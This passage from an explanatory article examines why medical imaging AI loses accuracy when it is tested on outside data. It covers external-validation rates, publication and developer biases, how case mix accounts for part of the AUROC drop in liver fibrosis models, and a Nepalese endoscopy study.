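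The paper interprets this as a sign that distribution shift harms calibration more than ranking. That may be true of F1, for which the researchers kept the original thresholds. But AUPRC has no threshold and depends only on the ranking and the prevalence of the disease. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC can fall because the disease is rarer in the new collection. A review that counted falls in AUPRC would find more of them than one that counted falls in AUROC, even with identical models and images.

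### How many point-of-care studies use outside data

The 81% applies only to algorithms that somebody tested externally, and most studies don't include such a test.

| Studies reviewed | Number | Share with an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in radiology, 2015–2019 | 535 | 31% |
| Classifying fetal ultrasound planes, 2015–2026 | 78 | 35% |
| Diagnosing lupus | 29 | 31% |
| Muscle and joint ultrasound | 16 | 0% |

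The fetal figure comes from *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026), which reports that 27 of the 78 studies used data from a new centre and that accuracy fell by a median of 0.064. This is another preprint without peer review, and some of its details are hard to verify, so the figures are only a rough guide. It covers only studies that tried to explain the model's output or measure its uncertainty. The last row is from *The use of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal ultrasound*, a 2024 review.

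*Automated analysis of digital medical images in cervical cancer screening* (Ledwaba, Saidu and colleagues, 2024) found 73 studies, 17 of which used portable devices. Of those 17, ten were feasibility studies, six used devices in clinical validation and one used a device already on the market. These stages don't show how many teams tested on outside data, since a device can go through a clinical trial at the hospital that supplied its training images. The separate review of breast and cervical cancer found only eight studies with an external test for the two diseases together. Ledwaba and colleagues searched the databases in the first half of 2022, before the cervical model's failure on the Samsung Galaxy J8 was published.

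*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* is a narrative review of selected studies, so it isn't designed to measure how often external tests find a drop in performance. It cites another review's finding that most studies of fetal growth problems lack external validation. Some of its evidence from routine use concerns image quality, not the accuracy of the software's answers. In Sierra Leone, for example, 81 health workers at seven facilities recorded 2,315 sets of sweeps, and 83.8% were good enough for remote or AI analysis.

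In the review of gestational-age models, one of 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country. That count reflects where the studies were done, which is separate from whether they were external validations. A study that trained and tested a model on women in Lusaka would add to the count without being an external validation. Clinics in poorer countries need external validations done in poorer countries, and Google's test in Nairobi met both conditions for its patients.

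Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee an external test either. The paper on lung clots cites a 2025 review of FDA-cleared radiology software, which found that only 29% of devices had been tested clinically and only 5% had been tested prospectively. Nearly half of the FDA's published summaries omitted the study design or the sample size.

### Why the published share may be wrong

**Unpublished failures** make drops in performance look rarer than they are. Suppose 100 teams test a model on outside data and 90 find a drop. If the other ten all publish but only half of the 90 do, the literature contains 45 drops in 55 tests, or 82%. The published rate would then be almost the same as the rate in the 2022 review, even though the true rate would be 90%. A summary of that review lists publication bias among its possible limitations. Publication bias can also make drops look more common than they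 are, because some researchers set out to show that a model doesn't transfer and may be more likely to publish if they find a drop.

**Developers often test their own products.** They choose the outside site, decide which images to exclude and know which result would help sales. Anderson, Marinovich and Houssami (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, reviewed independent tests of breast screening software and found limited evidence. But a developer's test can still be strict. The EasyScan GO trial, which the Global Good Fund paid for, covered eleven countries and reported a specificity well below the target.

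**Outside data may resemble the training data.** An external test can use data from a hospital in the next city with the same scanner or from a village clinic on another continent with a handheld probe, and the size of the drop depends heavily on that choice. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) compared models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings, and the results differed sharply between two outside collections. A simple model with an internal AUROC of 0.69 detected no murmurs in one collection and had an AUROC of 0.32, worse than chance, in the other.

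Developers also reuse the same public collections. If a team tries many designs on an outside collection and reports the best, it has used that collection for development, and the design will probably perform worse in a new clinic.

**Easy cases can raise or lower the number of drops found.** If the development images show only obvious disease and perfectly healthy patients, the internal score is too high, and part of the later drop corrects for that. Slide leakage in malaria datasets has the same effect. Easy external images hide a drop instead. The largest improvement in the 2022 review was on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. Errors in the reference standard at the new site, as with the handheld fetal scans in Georgia, make a drop look larger.

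Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases, so the 81% is good evidence that drops in performance are common but weak evidence of the exact rate.

### Splitting a drop into its parts

AUROC may fall at a new hospital because the model reads the new images badly or because the patients there are harder to diagnose. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?*, tried to separate these two causes. Their benchmark uses MRI, which isn't a point-of-care test, but the method would work for a blood film or a cervical photograph.

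Liver fibrosis is scarring, which pathologists grade from stage 1 to stage 4 (cirrhosis) using tissue from a biopsy or an operation. Liu and colleagues compared 11 models, two baselines of their own and nine from research teams, on how well they distinguished cirrhosis from the earlier stages. The training data came from 360 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The tests used 120 other patients from those hospitals and 70 from a third hospital, whose scanner was not used for any training images.

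AUROC depends on which patients make up the group without cirrhosis, though not on how common cirrhosis is. A stage 1 liver is easier to tell from a cirrhotic one than a stage 3 liver is. In the test group from the first two hospitals, 41 of the 57 patients without cirrhosis (72%) were at stage 1, compared with 5 of 23 (22%) at the third hospital.

An invented model shows the effect. Suppose its AUROC is 0.88 when it compares cirrhosis with stage 1 and 0.76 when it compares cirrhosis with stages 2 and 3. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

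- At the first two hospitals, 0.72 × 0.88 + 0.28 × 0.76 = 0.85.
- At the third hospital, 0.22 × 0.88 + 0.78 × 0.76 = 0.79.

The model loses 0.06 although it reads every scan exactly as well as before.

Liu and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with real scores. They reweighted the patients without cirrhosis from the first two hospitals to match the mix of stages at the third, then recalculated each model's AUROC. The difference between the original and reweighted AUROCs is the part due to case mix, and the remaining difference from the third hospital's AUROC is the residual.

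| Part of the fall | Median across 11 models |
|---|---|
| Total | 19.6 points |
| Case mix | 6.0 points |
| Residual | 13.7 points |

A point here is 0.01 of AUROC. Each row is a separate median, so the parts don't add up exactly.

The residual combines the effect of the scanner with differences in hospital, magnet strength and scanning protocol, and any differences between patients other than their stage of fibrosis. It is also uncertain, because only 23 patients at the third hospital had no cirrhosis. Across the 11 models, the residual ranged from a gain of 5.3 points to a loss of 33.3, and the 95% interval excluded zero for only three. A further 100 training runs gave a similar split (17.8, 5.6 and 12.6 points), but they used the same patients, so they don't remove the uncertainty from the small test group.

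The models' AUROC differed by a median of 12.2 points between two scanners of the same magnet strength at one hospital, compared with under 6 points for each of two radiologists who read the same scans. This suggests that the models are more sensitive to the scanner than radiologists are.

The radiologists also did worse at the third hospital. The senior radiologist's AUROC fell by about 15 points and the junior's by about 10, so the median model lost only 4.4 points more than the senior and 9.8 more than the junior. The two radiologists also agreed with each other less often there. Much of the models' drop therefore seems to come from scans that are harder for anyone to read. Two readers are a small sample, but most external tests could easily include human readers of the same images as a check.

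Models also varied widely around the median. The best model at the first two hospitals had an AUROC of 0.86 there and 0.49 at the third, which is no better than guessing. A simpler model, based on hand-designed measurements, fell from 0.82 to 0.78.

Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, would have hidden some of the failures. In a second task, telling stage 1 from the later stages, 66% of the test patients at the first two hospitals and 93% at the third had a later stage. A model that put every patient in the later group would therefore appear to improve from 66% to 93%. Ten of the 22 accuracy figures at the third hospital exactly matched that model's score. With the contrast-enhanced scans, the median AUROC for this task fell from 0.78 to 0.53 at the third hospital, but only five patients there were at stage 1, so Liu and colleagues don't rank the models on this task.

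### An endoscopy study in Nepal

Many studies report the total drop in performance and attribute it to one cause. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, collected 1,300 images from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal. A doctor had taken them with an endoscope, a flexible camera that passes into the gut. They trained two networks on each of two collections, HyperKvasir from Norway and GastroVision from Norway and Sweden, and tested them on the Nepalese images.

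| Training images | Network | F1, same collection | F1, Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| HyperKvasir | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| GastroVision | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Oli and colleagues attribute this very large fall to population shift, but the patients were only one of several things that changed. The team notes that endoscopes, bowel preparation, image colour and the frequency of each disease vary between regions. The device is recorded for only 226 of the 1,300 images (17%), so the study can't separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients.

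The labels also changed, because the Scandinavian collections use different categories, which the researchers matched to the Nepalese ones with specialists' help. Even within the Nepalese set, the labels are uncertain. Three medical experts labelled the same 100 images, and their agreement was 0.51 on anatomical landmarks and 0.53 on the section of the gut, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The hospital had also saved only the images the doctor thought worth keeping, and the researchers then favoured those that showed disease or a clear landmark.

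Another of the study's results counts against a purely biological explanation. Networks trained only on Nepalese images also did poorly on other Nepalese patients, with a mean average precision, weighting all categories equally, of 0.18 for one design and 0.30 for the other. Training them first on the Norwegian HyperKvasir images raised both scores to about 0.40, which would be unlikely if disease looked completely different in the two countries. The low scores for local training may also reflect the small number of images.

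Three checks would narrow down the cause. Nepalese specialists could relabel a sample of the Norwegian images to show how much of the fall comes from labelling. The researchers could also reweight the categories, as Liu and colleagues did with the stages of fibrosis, and compare scores across endoscopes in the 226 images whose device is known. The cause affects what a hospital should do next, because collecting more South Asian images would do little to fix a mismatch in labels.
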